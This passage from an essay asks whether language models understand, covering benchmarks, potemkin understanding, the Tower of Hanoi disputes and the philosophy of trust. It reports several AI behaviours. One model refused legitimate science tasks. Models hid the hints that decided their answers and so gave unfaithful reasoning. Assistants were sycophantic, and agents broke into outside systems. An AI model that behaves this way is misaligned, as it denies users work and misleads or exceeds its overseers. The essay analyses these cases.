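Some findings carry over to large models. Researchers have found features in these models that change the output when altered, and arithmetic methods that resemble the rotations on the 113-hour clock. According to Beckmann and Queloz, researchers at Anthropic can now trace the main steps by which Claude 3.5 models respond to particular prompts, including how one of them plans a poem or reaches a medical diagnosis. Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses a kind of rotation to count the characters it has written on a line and detect when the line is nearly full. The workspace-like representations that Gurnee and colleagues reported in July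 2026 add to this evidence. However, these accounts cover only particular mechanisms or prompts, and none comes close to the nearly complete description of the clock network.

It is harder to tell whether the failures carry over to large language models. A large model has seen maps, physics textbooks and descriptions of roadworks, so it could do much better on streets and gravity than the taxi and orbit networks, which had only routes and paths to learn from. But researchers discovered the impossible streets only because they could check every continuation against the true map of Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues say that their tests apply to worlds with a finite set of states and known rules for moving between them. A board game meets those conditions. Nobody has a complete list of the states a housing market can be in, so a model could have an equally incoherent picture of one without these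 tests being able to reveal it.

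## What tests of behaviour show

Nobody can yet inspect everything a large language model represents about a subject such as a housing market, so most claims about what these models understand rest on tests of their behaviour. A test measures performance, which is how a system did on particular questions on a particular occasion. People usually want to know about ability, which is what the system could do across a range of cases, including untested ones. Even if understanding is equated with ability, researchers still have to infer that ability from performance.

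A score supports the claim that a system understands a subject if a system that understands it would be likelier to get that score than one that doesn't. In terms of odds,

odds of understanding after the test = odds before × P(score | understands) / P(score | doesn't).

Suppose 95% of systems that understand tides would pass an exam on tides, and so would 90% of systems that have merely read the answers. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system understands tides by about 1.06, so it is almost no evidence of understanding. If the examiner rewrites the questions so that the old answers no longer fit, the pass rates might become 90% and 30%, and a pass would triple the odds. A failure can also be weak evidence. If a confusing layout makes 60% of the systems that understand and 70% of the others fail, a failure multiplies the odds by only 0.86.

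### High scores without understanding

The simplest way to get a high score without understanding is to have seen the answers. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) noted a possible sign of this in results from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. People did better on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 contest was a bit easier, but language models did worse on it. The 2024 problems had been public for longer, so they were more likely to be in the models' training data.

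Tests from psychology are also less informative when a model may have seen them in training. In the false-belief task, a character puts an object in one place and somebody moves it while the character is away. A child who can keep track of other people's beliefs expects the character to look in the original place. According to Keller and Eisenmann, GPT-4 did as well as people on a collection of such tasks, but the tasks came from earlier publications that its training data probably included. On a set that other researchers wrote from scratch, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people.

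A system can also do well on new questions by using a shortcut, a feature that goes along with the right answer in the test but not in general. If the right answer to every false-belief story is the first place mentioned, a system that always names the first place gets full marks without tracking anyone's beliefs. Tomer Ullman looked for this kind of failure by changing the stories slightly. In one well-known story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. In many of his examples, GPT-3.5 answered the original version correctly but gave the wrong belief for the changed one.

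Developers can make these problems worse without intending to. Chen and colleagues quote Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose a company trains 20 equally able versions of a model, and luck moves each version's score up or down by about 2 points (one standard deviation). The best of the 20 will score nearly 4 points above the average, and the company will announce that version. Chen and colleagues note that even top models overfit to popular benchmarks and then perform poorly when the data shift slightly.

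### Correct definitions, wrong applications

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, to write in an ABAB rhyme scheme. The model could explain the scheme clearly, but it produced words that don't rhyme. When asked about the result, it seemed to recognise that they didn't rhyme. The researchers call this combination potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly had nothing behind their facades.

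Their argument begins with why exams work for people. A person who wrongly thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. To state this exactly, they define an interpretation f of a concept as a function that labels every relevant piece of text 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). Call the correct interpretation c, and let H be the set of interpretations that people actually have. A keystone is a minimal set S of questions such that

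if f is in H and f(x) = c(x) for every x in S, then f = c.

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly understands the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers them correctly but still interprets the concept incorrectly in other cases.

If people held only two views of the haiku, the correct 5-7-5 and the mistaken 5-8-5, one question would be enough for a keystone, because only people with the correct view would say that a 5-7-5 poem is a haiku. A model that accepts any poem whose first line has five syllables would also say yes, but it would accept many poems that aren't haikus. Exams designed for people are valid tests of models if models misunderstand things only in the ways people do, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

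To measure how often this goes wrong, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models had to define each concept, then say whether examples fitted it, produce an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they failed at the other tasks after defining a concept correctly.

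| Model | Misclassified examples | Failed to produce an example | Failed to edit an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The paper reports 0.55 for classification because it doubles the error rate so that random guessing scores 1. This scaling is defensible, but the figure is easy to misread. The models classified about 72% of the examples correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Someone who had just read the models' definitions would probably expect much more than 72%.

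The researchers also checked whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept, or no consistent idea at all. They asked a model for an example (or a non-example) of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether its own text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so under 2% of the time. In another experiment, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. Claude asked how two people are related if a great-grandfather of one was the brother of a great-grandfather of the other. It correctly answered "third cousins", but then graded that answer as wrong.

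How strongly these results count against understanding depends on how people would do on the same tests, and the main results include no human comparison group. The paper relies on examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept supposedly wouldn't make. But students often memorise definitions before exams, so few teachers would accept that anyone who can define a concept can use it. The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, but it predicted later success only slightly better. Some of the errors may also be disputes about labels. The examples of psychological bias came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether a stranger's post shows the sunk cost fallacy.

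All the models in the table date from 2024 or early 2025, and published retests on newer models are hard to find, so 28% and 40% are not reliable estimates for current systems. The more durable result is that a good definition from a language model is weaker evidence of understanding than the same definition from a person.

### Low scores without a lack of ability

GPT-3.5's errors on Ullman's transparent-bag test seem to show that it couldn't track beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann describe later work by Pi and colleagues, who found that many of these errors arose because the models often didn't infer that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. Stating this explicitly removed many of the mistakes. These mistakes still show a failure of understanding, but it concerns transparent bags rather than beliefs.

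A model may also decline to answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, refused about 35% of the long practical tasks in a test called Agents' Last Exam because it flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". It also switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. Counting every refusal as a failure would have made the score reflect Anthropic's safety policy as much as the model's ability, and counting every finished task would have combined two models' work in one score. The evaluators reported the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone separately from those completed with Opus 4.8.

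The best-known dispute about this kind of error concerns *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles. They wanted problems that they could make harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of n disks on one of three pegs. The solver has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least

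2ⁿ − 1 moves,

which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In another, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacks of blocks. The researchers ran each model 25 times on each size of puzzle, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and used a simulator to check every move.

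On easy puzzles, standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Even when the prompt included the solution method, so that the models only had to carry out the steps, they failed at about the same size.

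### The replies about typing and impossible boats

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply to the Apple paper written mostly by Claude Opus, attributes the models' failures to the test. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat that holds three cannot get six or more pairs across, yet the original paper counted models as failing them. This objection is correct, and the revised version of the Apple paper uses fewer than six pairs. Apple's researchers answer that most models had already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

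Lawsen's other main argument was that the models knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but wouldn't or couldn't write out the answer. In someone else's replication, a model had written that it was stopping to avoid making its answer too long. Lawsen therefore asked several models for a short computer program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. The models produced such programs with "very high accuracy", though Lawsen admits running too few trials for a proper statistical test.

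The length limit can't explain most of the failures. By Lawsen's own figure of about 10 tokens per move, eight disks need some 2,550 tokens and twelve need about 41,000, both well under the limit of 64,000. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes long before the limit and suggests that the models misjudge how much room they have. But the models usually made a wrong move early, around move 40 for eight disks, whereas a model that merely cut its answer short would have made only correct moves up to that point.

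A better defence is that small slips add up. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the whole puzzle with probability

p^(2ⁿ − 1).

If a model gets each move right with probability 0.9973, it solves the whole puzzle 92% of the time with five disks, 50% with eight and 6% with ten. This looks like a collapse even though the model is equally reliable at every step. But the results don't quite fit a constant error rate, because larger puzzles seem to have made the individual moves harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always completed the 31 moves for five disks. With ten disks it could make more than 100 correct moves, but with twelve it went wrong before move 50. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the randomness from one model's choice of tokens, and it failed slightly earlier.

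Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, retested both puzzles on a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, each time restarting the model from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. The results were worse when two copies of the model took turns, and the copies often got stuck moving disks back and forth with legal moves.

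The results for River Crossing were very different. Once the researchers removed the impossible cases, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This is less impressive than it sounds, because one pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time, repeating the same simple trip for all 197 crossings. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where no such routine is available. The number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty, as Lawsen had said.

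Neither side's preferred test settles whether the models understood the Tower of Hanoi. A wrong list of moves is weak evidence that a model lacks understanding, because a person who understands long division will still make mistakes in a division with a thousand steps. A correct program is also weak evidence of understanding, because the standard solution is in many textbooks and a model could reproduce it from memory, as Shojaee and colleagues point out. The most important finding is that giving the models the method didn't help them. This suggests that they couldn't reliably carry out long procedures, whether or not they understood why the procedures work.

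*LEAD* (2026) reuses the Hanoi and checkers puzzles in a way that could separate the possible causes. Its prompts include the best strategy, and the model has to write down each move and the resulting position. Readers can then tell a wrong move from a right move followed by a wrong record of where the disks are. In one version of the test, the model sees only the current position and makes a single move, so earlier mistakes can't mislead it.

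### The right answer by the wrong rule

*Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where a model's answer is right but its method may not be. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles come from the ConceptARC collection, where each one is built around a simple idea such as "inside" or "above". The researchers gave models the grids as text or as pictures, and asked them to state their rule as well as give the answer.

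If the intended rule in a grid puzzle is to keep the shape that is inside another one, and the inner shape is also the smallest in every example, then "keep the smallest shape" gives the same answers, and a score can't distinguish the two rules. When the grids were text, the best models were as accurate as people, but their rules relied on surface features more often than people's rules did. When the grids were pictures, the models' accuracy dropped sharply, although many of the rules they stated still captured the intended idea and they failed to apply them. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the intended ideas with text and understated it with pictures.

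The study is especially useful to test designers because it scored answers and rules separately and compared the models' rules with people's. Its weakness is that a model may state one rule and use another. It tested models from 2025, and higher puzzle scores since then don't show whether newer models use the intended rules more often.

### The results of 2026

The ARC-AGI-3 scores of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, make it harder to read the Apple paper as proof that language models can't plan in unfamiliar situations. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported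 two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The scores differ because the model was run with different surrounding code. Van Duijn and colleagues call this code a "harness". It writes the model's prompts, processes its answers, calls its tools and keeps track of where things stand. The lower score comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The higher one comes from a Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The two scores measure different things about the system, much as a person's arithmetic scores with and without a notepad do, so neither is the "real" one. However, only the Standard score is suitable for comparing companies.

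Either score is much better evidence of understanding than an exam result, because a player who has to discover the rules can't simply recite them. The player must also predict what an action will do, which is close to answering what-if questions. But the score doesn't show which rules the model settled on, and a game responds immediately when the player gets something wrong. Goodhart's law also applies, since developers had six months to aim at this kind of game, and the rise from 0.5% doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to other tasks.

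The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a collection of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Between those dates, Epoch corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so some of the earlier failures may have been caused by errors in the test. Results like these make it implausible that models can only repeat or slightly rearrange what they have read. But because the test checks only the final answer, they don't show that a model could explain why a result holds or say which assumption it depends on.

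In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research tasks that had no answer key. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

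Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, the contrast with FrontierMath is striking. A competent engineer can build every part of an experiment without seeing which experiment would answer the question, and no exam with fixed answers tests the ability to choose that experiment. The study doesn't show that the agents understood nothing about their subject. Astra, which is newer than both models, might also do better.

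### What a good test would contain

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a system understands the Tower of Hanoi. Asking for the standard solution invites recitation, but a small change to the rules doesn't. With four disks, what would happen if the second-largest disk could never rest on the middle peg? The usual solution parks the three smaller disks on the middle peg so that the largest can go straight across, in 7 + 1 + 7 = 15 moves. The new rule forbids this. The largest disk now has to stop on the middle peg on its way, and the three smaller ones have to move as a group three times, which takes

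7 + 1 + 7 + 1 + 7 = 23 moves.

Someone who sees why the usual solution works can find this in a few minutes. The tester should invent such changes after the system's training ends and keep them private, because a published variant will soon be in another model's training data.

The tester should then compare the system's explanations with its actions. The tester could ask it to explain why the new puzzle takes longer, write out the 23 moves, and find the mistake in someone else's attempt. If the explanation is right but the moves are wrong, the tester can ask for one move at a time, or for a program, to find out whether the system misunderstands the idea or loses track of the disks. Rewording each question would show whether the result depends on the phrasing.

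People should take the same test with the same instructions, practice examples and time. If the model has a harness that stores notes, they should have paper. Chen and colleagues mention the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for neglecting this, "anthropofabulation", which means comparing machines with an idealised human who never makes mistakes. Very few people could recite 1,023 Hanoi moves without an error. The comparison should also cover which questions people get wrong, as well as how many. If people who have just correctly defined a bias misjudge the same Reddit posts as the models do, the posts are probably ambiguous. If they get those posts right and different ones wrong, the models have misunderstood the concept in a way that an exam written for people could easily miss.

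## Whether advice can be trusted without understanding behind it

People rely every day on lifts, thermometers and tide tables, none of which understands anything. Someone might reasonably rely on an AI system's advice in the same way, without asking whether the system understands it, if the advice is usually right. This is safe in some conditions and dangerous in others, and we can say fairly exactly how those conditions differ.

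### Relying on a tool and trusting an adviser

*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) distinguishes trust from reliance. For Baier, to trust someone is to depend on their good will, which means giving them an opportunity to harm you and not expecting them to take it. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used him as a clock, relied on his regular habits rather than his good will towards them. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. People can also keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. If somebody has poisoned food in the only local shop, people may still have to buy from it, and they may count on the new security guards to frighten the poisoner off.

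Baier also thinks that when we trust people, we trust them *with* something and leave them some discretion in looking after it. A patient who trusts a doctor with his health hopes that she will mention the lump he didn't ask about, which nobody expects of a thermometer.

A group of experts advising the European Commission proposed in 2019 that AI systems themselves, as well as the people behind them, should be worthy of trust. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that this is a mistake. He accepts that a person can be confident an AI system will do something, believe it competent, and be vulnerable if it fails. But he thinks the system can't betray anyone, because it feels nothing towards its users and nobody can hold it responsible. He compares the system to a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him but would be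 unwise to trust him. Ryan also worries that talk of trustworthy machines takes responsibility away from companies. On his account, eBay's customers rely on its algorithms but trust the company.

Ryan wrote about systems built for narrow tasks, so his claim that AI merely follows criteria set by its designers can't simply be extended to language models. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that these models meet the standards of several leading theories for representing the world. They leave open whether the models' outputs are stable enough to count as pursuing goals. If they aren't, a model has no good will to depend on, nor any ill will. Even if they are, stable goals wouldn't show that a model cares about the person asking.

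*Keep Trusting* treats trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a shared core. Ferrario (2025) finds it "somewhat disheartening" that the argument is still going on. The word "trust" matters less than the difference between what people expect of a tool and of an adviser. To rely on a tool, we need evidence that it works in the cases where we use it. We also expect an adviser to attend to our interests in situations that neither side foresaw.

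### The case for a track record

A weather simulation may involve more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, call a process like this opaque to a person who can't access and survey all the steps that justify its result. They argue that she can still be justified in believing the result. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Applied to computers, the principle is roughly:

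if S believes p because of m, and m is a reliable simulation, then S is justified in believing p.

S need not know how m works. Durán and Formanek do want reasons for thinking that m is reliable, and they name four sources:

- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- agreement among models built in different ways
- a history of successes and failures
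- expert knowledge

They consider the checks against mathematics and measurement much stronger than expert opinion alone. They also require each source to itself be reliable, and admit they can't say where this chain of checking ends.

In 2019 the bioethicist Alex John London argued that medicine should demand careful tests of an AI system's accuracy before it demands explanations. He compared AI systems with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. Confidence about mechanisms can also do harm. In the 1980s doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were a warning sign of sudden death, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed them. When researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs.

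Doctors who prescribe lithium rely on more than its good record. They may not know why it affects mood, but they know that the kidneys remove it from the blood. This lets them foresee when the record stops applying, such as when a patient is dehydrated and a normal dose may become dangerous. Lithium also stays the same from one year to the next, whereas a developer can replace a language model within months, and the old model's record doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

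Reliabilists themselves don't think past success is enough. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning. He describes reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up, so it is "not merely a matter of track record". His main example is a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to identify criminals from their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The program scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means that, given one photograph from each group, it would rate the criminal's higher about 95% of the time. (Durán treats this as the share of faces it classified correctly, which is slightly different.) When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the program, its accuracy fell to 48%, so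 the real labels did correlate with something in the photographs.

Durán denies that this justifies believing that a person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on law and social conditions, and the program has no connection with anything known about either. The biologist Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West suggested that it might have learned to detect smiles, which were more common in the photographs of people without convictions. Durán therefore asks that, besides performing well technically, a system be connected with established knowledge of the subject and be scrutinized by other people, for example by trying to replicate its results. He adds that a system may be reliable in only one place. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local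 doctors' best judgement.

These conditions bring reliabilism closer to its critics' view than it first appears. Someone, though not necessarily the program, has to understand crime or cancer well enough to say what range of cases is appropriate and which tests would expose a shortcut.

### What understanding adds

Understanding is useful in an adviser mainly because, as Beckmann and Queloz note, it helps with cases unlike earlier ones. A track record often includes few such cases. Suppose a system gets all 100 cases in a test right, but only five of them are unusual. A system that gets only 55% of unusual cases right would still get all five right about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The perfect score is therefore much weaker evidence about unusual cases than it seems.

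Understanding also makes mistakes easier to correct. A flood-warning system might start to fail after engineers widen a drain. If the system represents rainfall, slope and drainage separately, the engineers can update the drainage figure. If it only matches today's rain with past floods, they may have to wait for data from more floods before they can correct it.

An adviser that understands can also give reasons that other people can check. A resident who hears that her street will flood because the drain is narrow can reply that the engineers widened it last month. If she hears only that the system is right 83% of the time, she has no reasoning to check.

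People can supply some of this understanding themselves, as doctors do with lithium. But they have to notice that a case is unusual, and a fluent answer doesn't help them do that. A model may also use a shortcut to answer a particular question, even when there is evidence that it understands the subject. Chen and colleagues warn that trust based on a machine's apparent understanding can be misplaced.

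### How many new cases it takes

The two programs for falling objects allow a rough calculation. On the familiar cases in the test, LOOK-UP was right 83% of the time and EQUATION 76%. Chen and colleagues give no percentages for new cases and do not make this calculation, so the figures for new cases here are assumptions. Suppose that LOOK-UP is never right on new cases, because it returns nothing, and that EQUATION is still right 76% of the time. If q is the share of new cases, EQUATION is right more often when

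76 > 83(1 − q), which means q > 7/83 ≈ 8.4%.

With 5% new cases LOOK-UP is right 78.9% of the time and wins. With 10% it is right 74.7% of the time and loses. More generally, let f be LOOK-UP's lead on familiar cases in percentage points and n be EQUATION's lead on new ones. EQUATION does better once

q > f / (f + n).

The answer depends a good deal on the assumptions. LOOK-UP might use the nearest entry in its table instead of returning nothing, and EQUATION might do worse on new cases if many of them involve feathers.

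| LOOK-UP right on new cases | EQUATION right on new cases | EQUATION is better once new cases exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76% | 8.4% |
| 0% | 50% | 12.3% |
| 40% | 76% | 16.3% |
| 40% | 50% | 41.2% |
| 60% | 50% | Never |

The calculation also treats a blank as no better than a wrong answer. In practice a blank may be much better, because the user knows to ask somebody else. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1. EQUATION, which never leaves a blank, then scores higher only if more than 21% of cases are new, or more than 43% if a wrong answer loses 2 points. An adviser that knows little but stays silent outside its range can be safer than one that understands more and always answers. Language models can have the faults of both, because they may lack a sound method for a new case and still write a confident paragraph about it.

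The best policy is to use LOOK-UP for the times in its table and EQUATION for the rest. If 20% of cases are new, this gets 81.6% right, compared with 76% for EQUATION alone and 66.4% for LOOK-UP alone. It works because anyone can see whether a time is in the table. With a language model, nobody outside the company that built it (and perhaps nobody inside) can easily tell whether a question resembles something in the training text.

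The share of new cases isn't fixed, either. It may be 2% for years and then 50% in the month after an earthquake. Someone who picks an adviser based on its record in quiet years will have the wrong one for that month.

### Advice about values

Reliability has another limit. Durán and Karin Jongsma concede in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* that being justified in believing a medical system's output doesn't by itself justify acting on it. A system might predict very reliably that an operation will give a patient six more months, but whether she should have it depends on what she wants to do with that time.

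An answer that looks factual can also contain hidden values. Durán's example is the word "health". A programmer may define it by normal biological measurements, and the program then applies that definition to everybody. In a community that regards blood transfusions as harmful, people would count someone who has had one as unhealthy, even if that person's measurements are normal.

It is also hard to see how an adviser on values could earn a track record. We can check a claim about how far a stone has fallen by measuring the distance, but we have no agreed answers against which to check advice about when to break a promise. Developers can test how often a model agrees with a group of people, which is useful but doesn't show whether the model is right. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has raised the same difficulty about human moral experts, whose judgements we have no independent way to check.

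Alison Hills argued in 2009 that even if we could identify a good moral adviser, there would be something wrong with simply accepting its verdicts. She describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Eleanor asks a friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it without thinking further. Hills allows that Eleanor may *know* that it is wrong, if her friend is reliable, but she doesn't understand why. She couldn't defend her view to anyone, and she would have to ask again about leather. If she gives up meat, she does the right thing without responding to the reasons that make it right. Hills doesn't object to asking for advice and then thinking it through.

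Paulina Sliwa replies that people often ask for moral advice because they care about doing right and know that they might be biased or confused. A person who asks a wise friend and follows the advice can deserve full credit for what she does. David Enoch replies that moral mistakes usually hurt other people. If my friend is more likely than I am to be right, and I insist on using my own judgement, I expose others to a greater risk of being wronged for the satisfaction of working it out myself.

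Enoch's argument is convincing when a decision can't wait and the adviser really is better. With an AI system, the second condition is the difficult one, for the reason McGrath gives. Hills's argument is stronger when the person will face more cases of the same kind or has to answer to those affected, because a list of verdicts isn't enough to do either well. An AI system is therefore more useful on moral questions when it sets out considerations for people to weigh than when it announces a conclusion. This is true even if the system doesn't understand those considerations, just as people learn from a book of moral philosophy although the book understands nothing.

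### Learning from a model that nobody can see through

Emily Sullivan argues that when scientists try to gain understanding from a machine-learning model whose workings are hidden, the main obstacle is link uncertainty rather than the model's complexity. Link uncertainty is her term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about. One of her examples is a network that identifies skin cancer from photographs. Dermatologists already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so the network can add to their understanding even though nobody can follow its calculations. Another network supposedly inferred people's sexual orientation from their faces, but there was little evidence that the two were connected, so its accuracy explained almost nothing. The program for recognising criminals has the same defect.

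On this view, researchers can learn from a model by studying its internal workings, but they can also treat its output as a clue and look for independent evidence, by running an experiment or examining tissue under a microscope.

Beckmann and Queloz take Sullivan's work to show that how much we can understand *with* a language model depends notably on how much understanding there is *in* it. That is plausible for a model that explains things in words, since it can explain a connection badly or leave it out, but it isn't true of every source of information. Someone who reads in a table that a stone falls 4.9 metres in one second, 19.6 in two and 44.1 in three may notice that the distances are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 9, and discover that distance grows with the square of time, a law the table doesn't represent anywhere.

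### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

People who can't inspect a model often ask it to explain its output. A faithful explanation names what produced the output, but a model can give a sensible explanation that isn't faithful.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models disclose what influenced their answers. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers, or a piece of hidden data that contained the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had probably made the difference. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a hinted answer that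 was wrong. The models learned to choose it almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

A model can use hints like these without writing out its reasoning, so the results probably exaggerate the problem for long tasks, where the model needs written steps to reach an answer. The results come from models released in early 2025 and don't measure the rate in current ones. But they show that a model can write fluent, relevant reasoning that omits what decided its answer.

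Anthropic researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with a separately computed last digit. When they asked it how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. During training, it had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to do addition separately.

People, too, can leave out what influenced them when they explain their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. The shoppers said they chose based on quality, and none mentioned the position.

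Claude's account of carrying the 1 is still a good reason to believe that the answer is 95. An unfaithful explanation may work well for checking one conclusion, as long as each step is sound, but it is much worse for predicting what the system will do next. If a system's stated reason for advising against a loan is the applicant's income, but the advice actually depended on her postcode, the advice will stay the same when her income doubles. A user can test for this without looking inside the model by changing only the stated factor and seeing whether the advice changes, then doing the same with factors the system didn't mention. Because language models often use several methods at once, the test may show that the stated factor did affect the advice, but only slightly.

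### Understanding without good advice

An adviser can fully understand a question and still answer it badly. Chen and colleagues mention sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users or give answers that fit their stated preferences, even when those preferences rest on a mistake. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants gave more favourable feedback on a piece of writing if the user said they liked it, and often abandoned correct answers when the user questioned them. Training on human ratings probably contributes, because people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering.

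Better understanding doesn't prevent flattery and may make it more effective, since a system that understands a user well can tell which view she hopes to hear confirmed. A system can have a good track record and still flatter users, because test questions seldom reveal what the questioner wants to be true. One simple check is to ask for the same advice in two separate conversations, claim to favour opposite conclusions, and compare the answers.

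A system may also understand a request and still do more than was asked. Baier describes a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. He may mean well, and he knows what babysitting is, but he has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. A person hiring an adviser would want to know whether it understands the subject and what it does when nobody has set limits.

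## What an adviser on shared resources has to understand

Suppose a council can pay for 100 places on a scheme that helps tenants keep their homes, and asks an AI system who should get them. To give good advice, the system needs to know the households' circumstances, what a place would change for each of them, how people will behave once they know the rule, and what the council wants the scheme to achieve. Records help with all four, but they leave out something different in each case. Even if the system understood all of this, that wouldn't by itself mean it should make the decision.

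### Local circumstances

Economists have argued for a century about whether a central authority could know enough to allocate a whole economy's resources. This dispute, the socialist calculation debate, began with the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), he imagined a state that owns every factory and mine and has to choose between using a river for electricity and extending a coal mine. The state can see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, but if nobody buys or sells turbines and mining equipment, they have no prices, and the state has no common unit for comparing the costs of the two projects. Mises accepted that prices leave things out too. A waterworks might spoil a beautiful waterfall, and no calculation in money would include the loss, except perhaps through a fall in tourism.

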